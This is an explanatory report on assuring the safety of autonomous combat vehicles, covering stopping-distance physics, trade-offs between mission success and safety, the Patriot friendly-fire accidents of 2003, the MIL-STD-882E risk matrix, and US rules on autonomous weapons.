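# Assuring the safety of autonomous combat vehicles when mission and safety conflict

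## What is an autonomous combat vehicle, and what does it mean to assure one?

An autonomous ground vehicle is a land vehicle that senses, decides and moves for some period without a person driving it. An autonomous combat vehicle is one that an army intends to use in or near fighting. It may be unarmed, since armies also want these vehicles to haul supplies, scout and clear mines. Armies used uncrewed vehicles long before software could drive them. The Soviet Union sent radio-controlled tanks against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, and from 1942 the German army steered a small tracked demolition charge, the Goliath, by cable. In both cases, a person made every driving decision from a distance. Software now makes some of those decisions, so a software error can cause a heavy vehicle to hit a soldier or a civilian.

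The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for officials who test military systems during design, treats autonomy as delegating a task to a machine and AI as one means of getting the task done. A vehicle that runs entirely on hand-written rules can therefore be autonomous. Testers can score an AI component such as image-recognition software on its own, by counting how many people it finds in a set of pictures. To judge the vehicle's autonomy, they need the whole vehicle, a mission for it to carry out, and the people who will be around it.

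### Roles and levels of control

Scout vehicles go ahead of troops to look for the enemy. An early example is the American SARGE, a surveillance robot built on a Yamaha quad bike frame. Supply vehicles carry loads. In 2019 the US Army chose General Dynamics' MUTT to carry equipment for infantry squads. Breaching vehicles open a lane through mines and other obstacles so that others can follow. DOK-ING makes remote-controlled mine-clearing machines for this kind of work. Armed escorts use a weapon to protect troops or convoys. Ukraine's Droid TW 12.7 has a .50-calibre machine gun and could fill that role, though the brigade that publicized it reports using it to hold a position.

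A vehicle's role largely determines who is nearby when something goes wrong. Soldiers keep well clear of a breaching vehicle while it works, so its worst failure may be leaving a mine in a lane that troops then walk down. A scout vehicle is usually far from its own side but may be the first to come across a civilian. A supply vehicle spends all day within metres of the people it supplies.

How a vehicle is controlled is separate from its role. In remote driving, a person steers by watching a camera feed, as the operators of bomb-disposal robots such as the TALON do. In waypoint following, a person marks points on a map and the vehicle steers itself between them, for instance along a track that engineers have already checked. A person can also give the vehicle only a destination and let it choose its own route. The Autonomous Land Vehicle, which the US military research agency DARPA demonstrated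 around 1985, was an early machine that found its own way on and off roads.

Target detection is a separate function from driving or firing, and designers can add it at any of these levels. A remotely driven scout, for example, might carry software that marks warm shapes in a thermal image for its operator to judge. US policy, as set out in the Department of Defense guidebook, reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Under the same policy, a vehicle that fires only at targets an operator has picked is a semi-autonomous weapon system, even if it drives itself.

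Engineers also classify systems by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", the machine recommends an action and a person approves or rejects it. With a human "on the loop", a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. "Out of the loop" means that nobody oversees the machine while it acts. One vehicle can move through all three modes in an afternoon, and the Department of Defense tells testers to examine the transitions, as well as cases in which the design relies on a human who then fails to act. That last case is realistic for a combat vehicle, because if the enemy jams the radio link, a vehicle with a human on the loop no longer has anyone overseeing it.

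### From the camera to the brake

The example from here on is an uncrewed supply vehicle that follows soldiers on foot. It drives itself and carries a squad's water, ammunition and batteries through woodland and across fields.

The vehicle works in a cycle of sensing, mapping, planning and acting. Cameras record the scene, a laser scanner measures distances, a satellite receiver gives a position, and gyroscopes and wheel counters track how far the vehicle has moved and turned. Mapping software combines these signals into a map of the surroundings, showing, for example, passable ground, a tree trunk and four people walking ahead. The planner searches the map for a path that stays a set distance behind the last soldier, and a controller converts that path into throttle, steering and brake commands. The cycle repeats several times a second as the vehicle moves. Military writers describe much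 the same cycle as the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, a model of decision-making they apply to both people and machines.

Learned components, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, are mostly in the mapping stage. Nobody can write down every way a person or a patch of mud can look to a camera, so engineers train one neural network on labelled images to find people, and perhaps another to grade how easily the vehicle can cross the ground. Route planning can run on explicit rules. The Department of Defense divides the work this way in its sketch of an autonomous ground vehicle, which has a learned vision component, a rule-based navigator, and a further AI component that combines their outputs to decide on braking and steering. The sketch describes a road vehicle, but the same division applies to a combat vehicle.

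Rule-based software is often easier to inspect and verify, while learned software usually scales better to messy problems, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a research workshop. A designer who wants the supply vehicle to find people among trees has little choice but to accept a learned component that is hard to inspect, even though every later step in the cycle depends on it.

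A delay or a badly calibrated sensor at one stage can also cause a serious problem at a later one, so a vehicle can fail even if each of its parts passes its own tests. Suppose the supply vehicle is driving at 5 metres per second to catch up with the squad when a soldier 6 metres ahead drops to the ground. The vehicle travels 2.5 metres in the half second between the camera image and the first pressure on the brakes. Its braking distance is then roughly v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction between wheel and ground (the values here are illustrative), and g the acceleration of gravity. On firm dry soil, with μ at 0.6, the braking distance is 2.1 metres, and the vehicle stops more than a metre short of the soldier. On wet clay, with μ at 0.3, it is 4.2 metres, and the vehicle hits him. The detector and the brakes both worked, but the planner's assumption about grip came from trials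 on dry ground.

### What changes from a road car

A self-driving car can rely on lanes, signals, right-of-way rules that most other drivers follow, and a database of streets with live traffic reports. The supply vehicle has none of these. Its map may be years old, or a week of shelling may have made it wrong. Tall grass reflects a laser pulse much as a wall does, although the vehicle could drive through it. The grass can also hide a ditch.

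People also look different on a battlefield. The vehicle has to detect soldiers who are trying to stay hidden, such as one lying in camouflage behind a log, whereas pedestrians generally want drivers to notice them.

When an autonomous road vehicle can't handle a situation, it can often pull over and request help. The vehicle in the Department of Defense's sketch does this at a construction site, where a remote operator guides it past the workers and then hands control back. This requires a safe place to stop and a working radio link. In combat there may be neither, because opponents routinely jam radio and satellite navigation, and a stationary vehicle is an easy target.

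Civilian engineers have dealt with parts of this problem. Farrell and colleagues include the case of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable by sonar, with no satellite positioning and poor communications, in currents that its designers can only partly predict. They also include a drone for inspecting underground mines, which retraces its path and lands if it loses its signal. These precedents are useful for the supply vehicle up to a point, but an enemy, unlike rock or seawater, can wait to block signals until the vehicle is crossing open ground.

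That opponent is probably the most fundamental difference. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) reports the view of a series of US workshops that open surroundings, which can change abruptly and may contain adversaries, make every part of assurance harder, from writing requirements to certification. One reason is that an opponent can make rare failures common. If a person-detector fails on a combination of shape and shadow that occurs once in a hundred thousand encounters, the resulting accidents will be rare on public roads, but an opponent who discovers the combination can produce it on purpose every time. A failure rate measured in ordinary driving therefore gives no upper limit on the failure rate under attack.

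Data are also scarce. Car makers can collect driving data on the roads where their cars will operate, but an army cannot test its vehicles on a future battlefield. Its test vehicles cover short distances on training ranges, in peaceful conditions. Driving more kilometres on those ranges would not provide realistic data on how adversaries will behave in future conflicts. The Department of Defense warns that such data do not exist, and that adversaries actively conceal their plans and mislead observers about them.

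### Hazard, risk and assurance

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in narrow senses. The usual American source for their definitions is a military standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the amended version of September 2023 as current. The standard defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned ..." resulting in death, injury or damage. The condition can be in the vehicle or its surroundings. The standard calls the unplanned event a mishap, and the mechanism that triggers the hazard a causal factor. SEBoK's *System Safety*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, reproduces the definition of a hazard.

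One hazard for the supply vehicle is moving while an undetected soldier lies in its path. The causal factor might be mud on a lens, or training images that showed only people standing up. The mishap is running him over. Keeping these apart is useful because different causal factors need different remedies. A lens wiper would remove the mud but wouldn't fix the gap in the training images.

Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The supply vehicle may scrape some paint off on a tree every day, and run over a soldier once in many thousands of hours. Running over a soldier is the greater risk despite being much less likely, which a safety record that only counted collisions would not show. In the Department of Defense's standard, the risk of a particular event, such as a test or a demonstration, also applies to a specified configuration of hardware and software. An estimate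 for last month's software is at best indirect evidence about this month's.

The operating conditions are the terrain, weather, speed, people, enemy action and communications for which someone has approved the vehicle. An approval for the supply vehicle might limit it to woodland tracks and open fields, in daylight and without snow, at no more than 8 kilometres per hour within 20 metres of a person, and with radio contact at least once a minute. Any claim of safety is meaningless without these limits. Topcu and colleagues describe assurance in general as "context-dependent and not once and for all", meaning that an argument for safety holds only for the surroundings, faults and threats that its makers assumed. If it snows, the argument for the supply vehicle's safety no longer holds, even though the vehicle itself hasn't changed.

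Verification means checking whether the engineers built the vehicle as specified. Validation means checking whether it does what its users need, in surroundings as realistic as the testers can arrange. A vehicle can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the specification requires the supply vehicle to stop at least 3 metres short of any standing person. Testers set up standing mannequins in a field, the vehicle stops correctly in every run, and verification is complete. Then a squad takes it on an exercise, comes under simulated fire and lies down. The specification covers only standing people, so the vehicle can meet it and still be no use to these soldiers, and could kill them.

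Better specifications would help, but they are hard to write. A tester cannot measure compliance with "follow the squad safely". "Stay 10 metres behind the last soldier" is measurable, but a vehicle that obeys it will get lost in a dense thicket. The Department of Defense lists requirements that are too broad, too narrow or untestable among the main difficulties with autonomous systems, and Topcu and colleagues call the lack of clear requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

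Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that the vehicle will behave acceptably in its stated operating conditions. Soldiers may trust the supply vehicle without enough justification because it has followed them for a week without trouble, or distrust it because of one alarming lurch, and they may be wrong in either case. The Department of Defense therefore separates trust, which varies from one soldier to the next, from trustworthiness, a property of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Evidence for trustworthiness can come from tests, simulation, mathematical proof and analysis of the design, and engineers often combine it in a written argument called an assurance case. How much evidence is enough for a machine with learned components is still an open question. Farrell and colleagues describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved and observe that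 much current practice mirrors methods for conventional computer-controlled machinery.

### What goes when the driver goes

The driver of an ordinary supply truck helps keep it safe. She slows down when the soldiers ahead start to crouch, feels the wheels slip, understands a raised fist, and notices that the man waving from the ditch is wounded. The truck's specification includes none of these abilities, because the army supplies them separately, through training and experience.

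Without the driver, the vehicle will have each of those reactions only if an engineer thought of it months earlier and a tester checked it. This is why the Department of Defense writes in the guidebook that autonomy "shifts tremendous safety responsibility from the user to the designer, developer, and tester". The guidebook describes transferring operators' accumulated safety knowledge into a design as a massive undertaking, and adds that a human operator is an independent layer of protection. Software is less likely than a driver to catch the engineers' mistakes, because the same engineers wrote it on the same assumptions.

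Assurance is even harder because safety is a negative claim. One run can show that the supply vehicle can follow a squad, but showing that it will not crush anyone requires ruling out every dangerous combination of ground, light, posture and software state, which no finite set of runs can do in open country. The Department of Defense cites surveys from a 2022 workshop on testing autonomous systems in which participants rated safety the most critical challenge.

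The Department of Defense acknowledges that accidents with its systems kill several people every year even with highly trained operators, so a vehicle without a driver could in principle be safer. Some responsibility stays with the people who use the vehicle. A commander still chooses whether to send the supply vehicle through a village at dusk, and a squad leader may still carry a stop button. But they may not fully understand how the vehicle behaves, so they depend on designers and testers to tell them its limits. The testers are also at risk, because they often have to start work before anyone knows all the ways the vehicle can fail, and some of them will be in the field with it.

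## Where do mission success and safety conflict?

A design choice that makes an autonomous combat vehicle more likely to complete its mission often makes it more dangerous to somebody, and it matters who is endangered. Soldiers near the vehicle are at risk from it, but they also get its water, ammunition or covering fire, and they can learn how it behaves. Civilians usually get only the risk, and they have never trained with the vehicle and carry no beacon that marks them as neutral. An accident can also destroy the vehicle and its cargo. A cautious design can harm people who depend on the mission but may never come near the vehicle, such as a wounded soldier two kilometres away who needs the blood plasma on board.

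### Speed against stopping distance

A vehicle is exposed to fire for as long as it takes to cross open ground. Crossing 500 metres takes a minute at 30 km/h and half a minute at 60 km/h, so armies want speed, but stopping distance grows faster than speed.

As with the supply vehicle and the soldier who dropped to the ground, it has two parts: the distance v·t that the vehicle covers during the delay t, and the braking distance. To stop the vehicle, the brakes have to remove its kinetic energy, ½mv², where m is its mass. On level ground the friction force is at most μmg, and over a braking distance s it does work equal to μmg·s. Setting the two equal gives s = v²/(2μg). The mass cancels, so in this simple model a loaded vehicle stops as quickly as an empty one. The total is

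d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

The vehicle can stop in time only if d is no longer than the range at which it detects the obstacle. Putting that range in for d and solving for v gives the top safe speed:

v = −μgt + √((μgt)² + 2μgd)

With a delay of half a second, the limits are as follows.

| Detection range | Top safe speed, μ = 0.5 | Top safe speed, μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 42 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 40 m | 63 km/h | 50 km/h |
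| 80 m | 92 km/h | 73 km/h |

Detection range matters much more here than reaction time. With a detection range of 40 metres and μ = 0.5, halving the reaction time raises the speed limit only from 63 to 67 km/h. Overestimating grip is dangerous. If μ is actually 0.3, a vehicle driving at 63 km/h is still doing about 40 km/h when it reaches the obstacle.

The formula's speed limits are also optimistic. On a downhill slope of 20 per cent with μ at 0.3, gravity cancels about two thirds of the braking force, and the limit for a 40-metre range drops from 50 to about 30 km/h. A soldier lying in long grass may become visible only at 15 metres, which limits the vehicle to 36 km/h even on the better ground. The formula also assumes that the obstacle stays still. Deva Ramanan, who directed an autonomous-vehicle centre at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out at a 2022 panel covered by Military Times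 that adversaries may deliberately move in ways that are hard to predict.

The people in front of the vehicle, who are often from its own side, bear this risk. *Ensuring Safe Control of Automated/Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (Underhill, Delecki and Sullivan, 2025) observes that personnel and vehicles mix in many off-road operations. Designers can tie the speed limit to the range the sensors are currently achieving, estimate grip from wheel slip, and set a much lower limit near known friendly positions. All three measures slow the vehicle, sometimes in view of the enemy.

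### Stopping against survival

Besides being an easy target, a stationary vehicle may block other vehicles. Engineers typically clear a lane through a minefield just wide enough for one vehicle. If an autonomous vehicle halts in that lane because of a sensor fault, every crew behind it has to wait within range of the enemy, reverse, or drive around it through the mines. The stop puts those crews at risk, and there may have been no one in front of the vehicle for it to protect. A squad may also have to walk out under fire to recover the vehicle.

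Autonomous combat vehicles still need an emergency stop. In a 2023 talk, Frank Fratrik of the safety-engineering company Edge Case Defense showed a video of a crewed tank whose throttle reportedly stuck as it drove onto a trailer, and asked what would stop an uncrewed one. His slides, *Model-Based Systems Engineering (MBSE) for Iterative MIL-STD-882E Autonomous Ground Vehicle Safety Programs*, describe how the main protection changes as a vehicle matures. At first a safety driver sits on board. Later the vehicle runs empty, while an observer holds a stop button and everyone else stays at a distance. Developers then rely on obstacle detection to stop the vehicle, and finally on obstacle avoidance, which lets it keep moving.

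Mining companies can stay at the second stage for years because they can run driverless haul trucks in a zone closed to people. An army often can't, since its vehicles have to work close to troops. Fratrik asks how much time and space a stop button needs to be effective, and the stopping formula gives a rough answer. If an observer takes 1.5 seconds to react and the machine takes another half second, a vehicle at 30 km/h on ground with μ = 0.5 travels about 24 metres before it stops.

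The observer also has to be close enough to see the danger. At the US Army's trials at Fort Hood in summer 2022, a safety observer followed every robotic vehicle. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Orlowski, who managed the programme, told the panel that the Army needed to move away from this. In combat, the observer would be exposed to the fire that the uncrewed vehicle was supposed to protect people from.

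Designers usually respond by giving the vehicle more than one fallback state. It might brake hard for a person in its path, but after a sensor fault it might pull out of the lane before stopping, retrace its path, or move slowly to the next cover. The onboard software then has to determine which option is least dangerous after part of the vehicle has failed.

### Sensors and radios against concealment

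Cameras only receive light, but radar and laser scanners send out energy and measure what comes back, so an enemy with the right receiver can detect them. An enemy can often detect a radar from well beyond the distance at which the radar detects anything. The radar's signal weakens with the square of the distance on its way to the enemy, while its echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power because it spreads out again on the way back. Many laser scanners use near-infrared light, which some night-vision equipment can detect.

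Emissions can also draw fire from one's own side. In March 2003, the radar of a US Patriot air-defence battery locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot fired a radar-homing missile at the battery (Associated Press, 2003). The pilot had mistaken it for an enemy missile site.

Switching off the laser scanner and relying on cameras would make the vehicle harder to detect, but might cut its own detection range at night from 40 metres to 20. By the table above, that would lower its top safe speed at μ = 0.5 from 63 to 42 km/h. Keeping the old speed would put nearby soldiers in more danger of being run over. Leaving the scanner on puts them in more danger of shelling, because an enemy who locates the vehicle also locates the squad. Designers look for compromises such as thermal cameras, lower scanner power, or short bursts of scanning when the cameras are unsure. Radio transmissions can also reveal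 the vehicle. Remote driving needs continuous video, whereas a vehicle that navigates by itself can transmit briefly and rarely, though its operator then knows less about what it is doing.

### The stop button against jamming

Engineers can build a remote stop in two ways. In the first, the vehicle halts when it receives a stop command. If the command is jammed, the vehicle keeps driving. In the second, the operator's handset sends a "keep going" signal several times a second, and the vehicle halts when the signal stops. This design fails safe on a test range, but on a battlefield it lets the enemy halt the whole convoy by jamming the signal. The steady signal also makes the operator easier to find.

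The time a vehicle waits before reacting to a lost signal trades the danger of stopping too late against the danger of stopping unnecessarily. If a soldier presses stop while the link is jammed, a vehicle moving at v metres per second with a wait of T seconds travels a further v·T metres before it begins to react. At 8 km/h and a wait of 2 seconds, this is about 4.4 metres, enough to reach someone who has fallen just ahead. A wait of 0.2 seconds reduces the distance to less than half a metre, but hills and tree trunks will then probably block the signal long enough to halt the vehicle repeatedly, even without enemy jamming.

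The Department of Defense warns testers that an opponent can deceive a data link as well as disrupt it. An enemy who can imitate the "keep going" signal could keep a vehicle moving after its operator has tried to stop it, so the signal needs authentication. Designers can also add a stop button on the hull and an obstacle detector that works without radio. People nearby are then protected by more than the remote link, and the vehicle can tolerate longer gaps in that link. However, someone has to come within arm's reach of a vehicle that is operating unsafely to press the button.

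### Caution against passable brush

A vehicle that treats all tall grass and saplings as solid will take long detours or stop at the edge of a field, but if it treats them as harmless, it will eventually hit a stump or a person hiding there.

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that a shape contains a person. Let F be the harm of braking for an empty bush and M the harm of driving into a person. Braking is the better choice when p·M > (1 − p)·F, or equivalently when p > F/(F + M). If designers treat hitting a person as 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle should brake whenever p exceeds about 0.01 per cent. Software can rarely reduce the estimated probability of a person in a bush to that level, so the vehicle would hardly move in dense undergrowth.

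The ratio changes in combat. A needless stop under fire may lead to deaths, which raises F and therefore the threshold for braking. The vehicle then runs a greater risk of hitting somebody when soldiers are most likely to be lying in the undergrowth and civilians are most likely to have taken cover.

Better sensing eases the conflict. Laser pulses that return from behind grass suggest that the grass is thin, and a thermal camera may pick out a warm body. Designers can also have the vehicle slow down instead of choosing between stopping and carrying on. At 1 metre per second, with a friction coefficient of μ = 0.5, it stops in 0.6 metres, so a late detection, or even a contact switch on a long bumper, can still prevent serious injury. However, slowing down keeps the vehicle in the open for longer, which is worst when others are waiting for it.

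### Quick engagement against friendly and neutral lives

An armed escort that takes ten seconds to identify a target may lose the convoy it is guarding, but if it fires within a second it may kill someone on its own side or a bystander. Official inquiries into two accidents with the Patriot, a US air-defence missile system, describe this conflict in unusual detail. Patriot crews had to supervise software that identified threats faster than they could, so the accidents are relevant even though the Patriot is not a self-driving vehicle.

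In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person must authorize each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person intervenes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot over more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode's logic to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. The Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but ballistic missiles left too little time for anything else, and the Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War.

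On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the main source, found that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Criteria based on what Iraq was known to have would have been much narrower.

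The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which is designed to answer coded radio signals automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. The battery could query the encrypted code but had not loaded the simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was working on its own. The Army had trained the crew to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

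US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors. Five were on the Patriot side, including the rules. The British account is more useful to a designer, because a faulty transponder alone should not get an aircraft shot down. The British commander who reviewed the findings recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

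After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted to check again before any launch. Hawley writes that they had crews put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April 2003, a missile track appeared, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that crews should prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired once a launcher was ready, and the interceptor killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference rather than a real missile, and writes that the interceptor's own seeker found the jet.

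Central Command gave a different account. In its summary, as related by The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed. The command centre then ordered the launch. The summary does not explain how trained crews confused a jet with something much faster. Hawley's account offers an explanation, though he published it 14 years later. In either version, the crews had less of a check than they believed. Agreement between two radars that run the same classification software is weak evidence, because the same error can affect both. A standby switch gives no protection if the person giving the order has forgotten what "ready" will do.

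A later review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, and none of those missiles did any damage. In the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft amount to about one per 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of the 11 engagements, or nearly one in five. When friends vastly outnumber enemies, even a very low error rate can make wrongful engagements a large share of the total. An armed escort in a town will face a similar imbalance, because civilians will far outnumber attackers.

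The board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF, which had also performed badly in exercises. It also called for better data sharing between air-defence systems, safe return corridors for aircraft, and more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley doubts that such control can be reliable, because people are poor at watching a system that almost never errs and then intervening within a minute. He considers an automated system with a badly trained crew to be, in effect, fully automated. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports him on training. After 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had lost some of the skills needed to track friendly aircraft.

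Removing automation would not end such accidents. In March 2026, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot them down by mistake while responding to Iranian drones. All six crew members survived, and the investigation was still open at the time of the article.

The most transferable lesson for armed ground vehicles may be not to treat a missing identification signal as evidence of an enemy, as the Patriot's software did with missing IFF replies. A vehicle that treats people without a beacon this way will endanger every civilian and any soldier whose battery has died. Designers can program the vehicle not to fire when a beacon replies, without ever treating a missing reply as permission to fire. They can also require an operator's approval, but this slows the response and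 relies on a radio link that the enemy may jam.

### Is a failed mission a safety harm?

The Department of Defense's guidebook for testers says that safety problems affect people who have contact with the machine, including testers, maintainers and operators. It does not list people who die because the machine never arrived. They come up only in the guidebook's discussion of ethics, in an example where commanders want a system for an imminent operation. The system has not been tested in some of the conditions expected and has already misbehaved several times, but fielding it now might save lives. The department does not say whether fielding it would be right.

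One view is that these deaths belong in the safety calculation. The purpose of safety engineering is to keep people from harm, and a soldier who bleeds to death waiting for plasma is harmed as much as one killed by the vehicle. Leaving out such deaths biases decisions towards designs that stop early and often. In an invented example, a cautious design accidentally kills one person per 1,000 missions and fails 200 of those missions, while a bolder design kills three people and fails 50. If each failed mission leads to 0.05 deaths on average, the totals are 11 deaths for the cautious design and 5.5 for the bolder one.

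But the result depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.05 lives lost per failed mission. At 0.005, the cautious design is better, with 2 deaths against 3.25. The break-even point is about 0.013. Testers can estimate accident rates at least roughly from trials, but lives lost per failed mission are harder to estimate because they depend on a battle that has not happened and on what the troops would have done without the vehicle.

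Critics object that weighing the lives a mission saves against deaths in accidents can excuse almost any risk. The people who want to field the vehicle will often supply the estimate of lives saved, and a large enough estimate outweighs any accident record. Accident victims are identified and their deaths investigated, but hardly anyone goes back to check the forecast of lives saved. The comparison also uses benefits to some people to offset harm to others. A civilian killed by the riskier design gains nothing from the soldiers it saves and had no say in choosing it.

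The objection is a good reason to distrust the numbers, but the harm is still real. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that approval to be given, so the restriction effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck. MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026) shows what can happen when protection fails. It gives an unnamed official's account of an Army investigation, though nothing in it suggests that a safety restriction was to blame.

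A workable approach is probably to count both mission failures and accidents, but separately, so that nobody can hide one in the other. Fratrik's advice to distinguish safety functions from mission functions is consistent with this. Anyone who claims that a riskier vehicle will save lives should then have to compare it with the realistic alternative, which may be a crewed truck or an hour's delay, and support the claim with evidence as good as that demanded for the accident rate. Harm to civilians may need a fixed limit that applies regardless of the forecast military benefit.

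## Who decides how much risk is acceptable, and on what argument?

In the US military, the larger a risk is, the more senior the official who has to accept it. Engineers assess the size of a risk using the system-safety standard MIL-STD-882E, as amended in September 2023. According to slides from a 2024 conference of NDIA, the US defence industry's association, a working group found 62 gaps in revision E, and the Air Force would write a revision F to replace it if the services' safety specialists recommended one. Revision E was still in use in May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force (2026) cited it in safety rules for one of its test centres.

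### The risk matrix

The standard sorts mishaps into four severity classes. A death or permanent total disability is Catastrophic, a permanent partial disability is Critical, an injury that makes someone miss a day's work is Marginal, and anything less is Negligible. Engineers then estimate how likely the mishap is over the life of one vehicle and read the risk level from a matrix. The percentages below are examples from the standard's appendix, and a programme can set its own.

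| Probability over one vehicle's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (0.0001% to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 0.0001%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

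The supply vehicle might move while an undetected soldier lies in its path, a hazard whose severity is Catastrophic. If a soldier lies in the vehicle's path 100 times during its working life, and its software misses one such soldier in 2,000, the chance of at least one fatal accident is about 5 per cent. That makes the probability class Probable and the risk High. The designers could limit the vehicle to walking pace near soldiers and fit a bumper that cuts the power on contact. If these measures together prevented 99 of every 100 deaths, the chance would fall to 0.05 per cent, the probability class to Remote, and the risk to Serious.

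To reach Medium, the designers would have to make the vehicle another 500 times safer. They can never reach Low, because the Catastrophic column has no Low. The Remote class is also wide, so a vehicle that kills one soldier in 2,000 vehicle lifetimes gets the same rating as one that kills one in 900,000. An army with 2,000 of the less safe vehicles should expect to lose about one soldier to them over their lifetimes.

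The standard defers to a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.02, on who may accept a risk, according to the scope note in Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety*. A programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. A Serious risk needs approval from a programme executive officer, who is responsible for a group of related programmes, and a High risk needs approval from the service's top acquisition official. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the future users must also agree. These approvals must come before the programme exposes anyone to the hazard, even in a test. The soldiers who will walk in front of the supply vehicle therefore have a representative, at least on paper, but the civilians in the next village have none.

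The chain of command for these programmes is changing. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a "direct reporting" portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. If a ground vehicle programme moves to that manager, different people may end up accepting its risks.

### How much the software controls

The figure of one missed soldier in 2,000 was an assumption. New software has no accident history to base such an estimate on, and its failure rate can change with every update. The standard therefore grades software by how much control it has and how bad the result of an error could be.

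Software is "autonomous" if it controls dangerous hardware and neither a person nor a separate device could step in before the mishap. It is "semi-autonomous" if an independent safeguard has time to act. Lower categories cover software that needs another part of the system to complete its command, software that only informs an operator, and software with no effect on safety. When a soldier drops to the ground 6 metres ahead of the supply vehicle, no operator can react in time, so the braking software is autonomous. Because the soldier could die, the software is also at the highest level of criticality. The developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If they skip any of this work, they have to record the software's contribution to the risk as High. An independent bumper switch would make the software semi-autonomous, but the required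 work is the same for both categories when someone could die.

This scheme suits a planner that engineers wrote as explicit rules much better than it suits a learned person-detector. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, so a reviewer can read every line without finding out whether the network will recognise a soldier under a groundsheet.

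*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) argues more broadly that the military standard gives little detail on which safeguards suit which level of risk. It proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, which would give engineers more specific instructions. But ISO 26262 rates a hazard partly by how easily the driver could avoid the harm, and the supply vehicle has no driver. Newer Pentagon rules cover how developers write the code. An instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

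### Extra rules for weapons

Armed vehicles must also comply with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, even if a person drives them remotely. The directive leaves out unarmed vehicles, so it applies to the armed escort but not to the supply vehicle, which can also kill a soldier.

The directive's best-known rule is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". More concrete requirements also apply to the escort. Testers must try it against an opponent who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. It must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended; otherwise it must break off or request instructions. Its operators need a display they can understand and a clear way to switch the escort off. If it is a semi-autonomous weapon, which fires only at targets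 an operator has picked, it may not pick new targets when the enemy jams its radio.

An escort that selects its own targets generally needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before formal development starts, and again before an army unit receives it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Members of Congress drafted a provision that would require the secretary of defense to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and give the reason (recorded in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI legislation).

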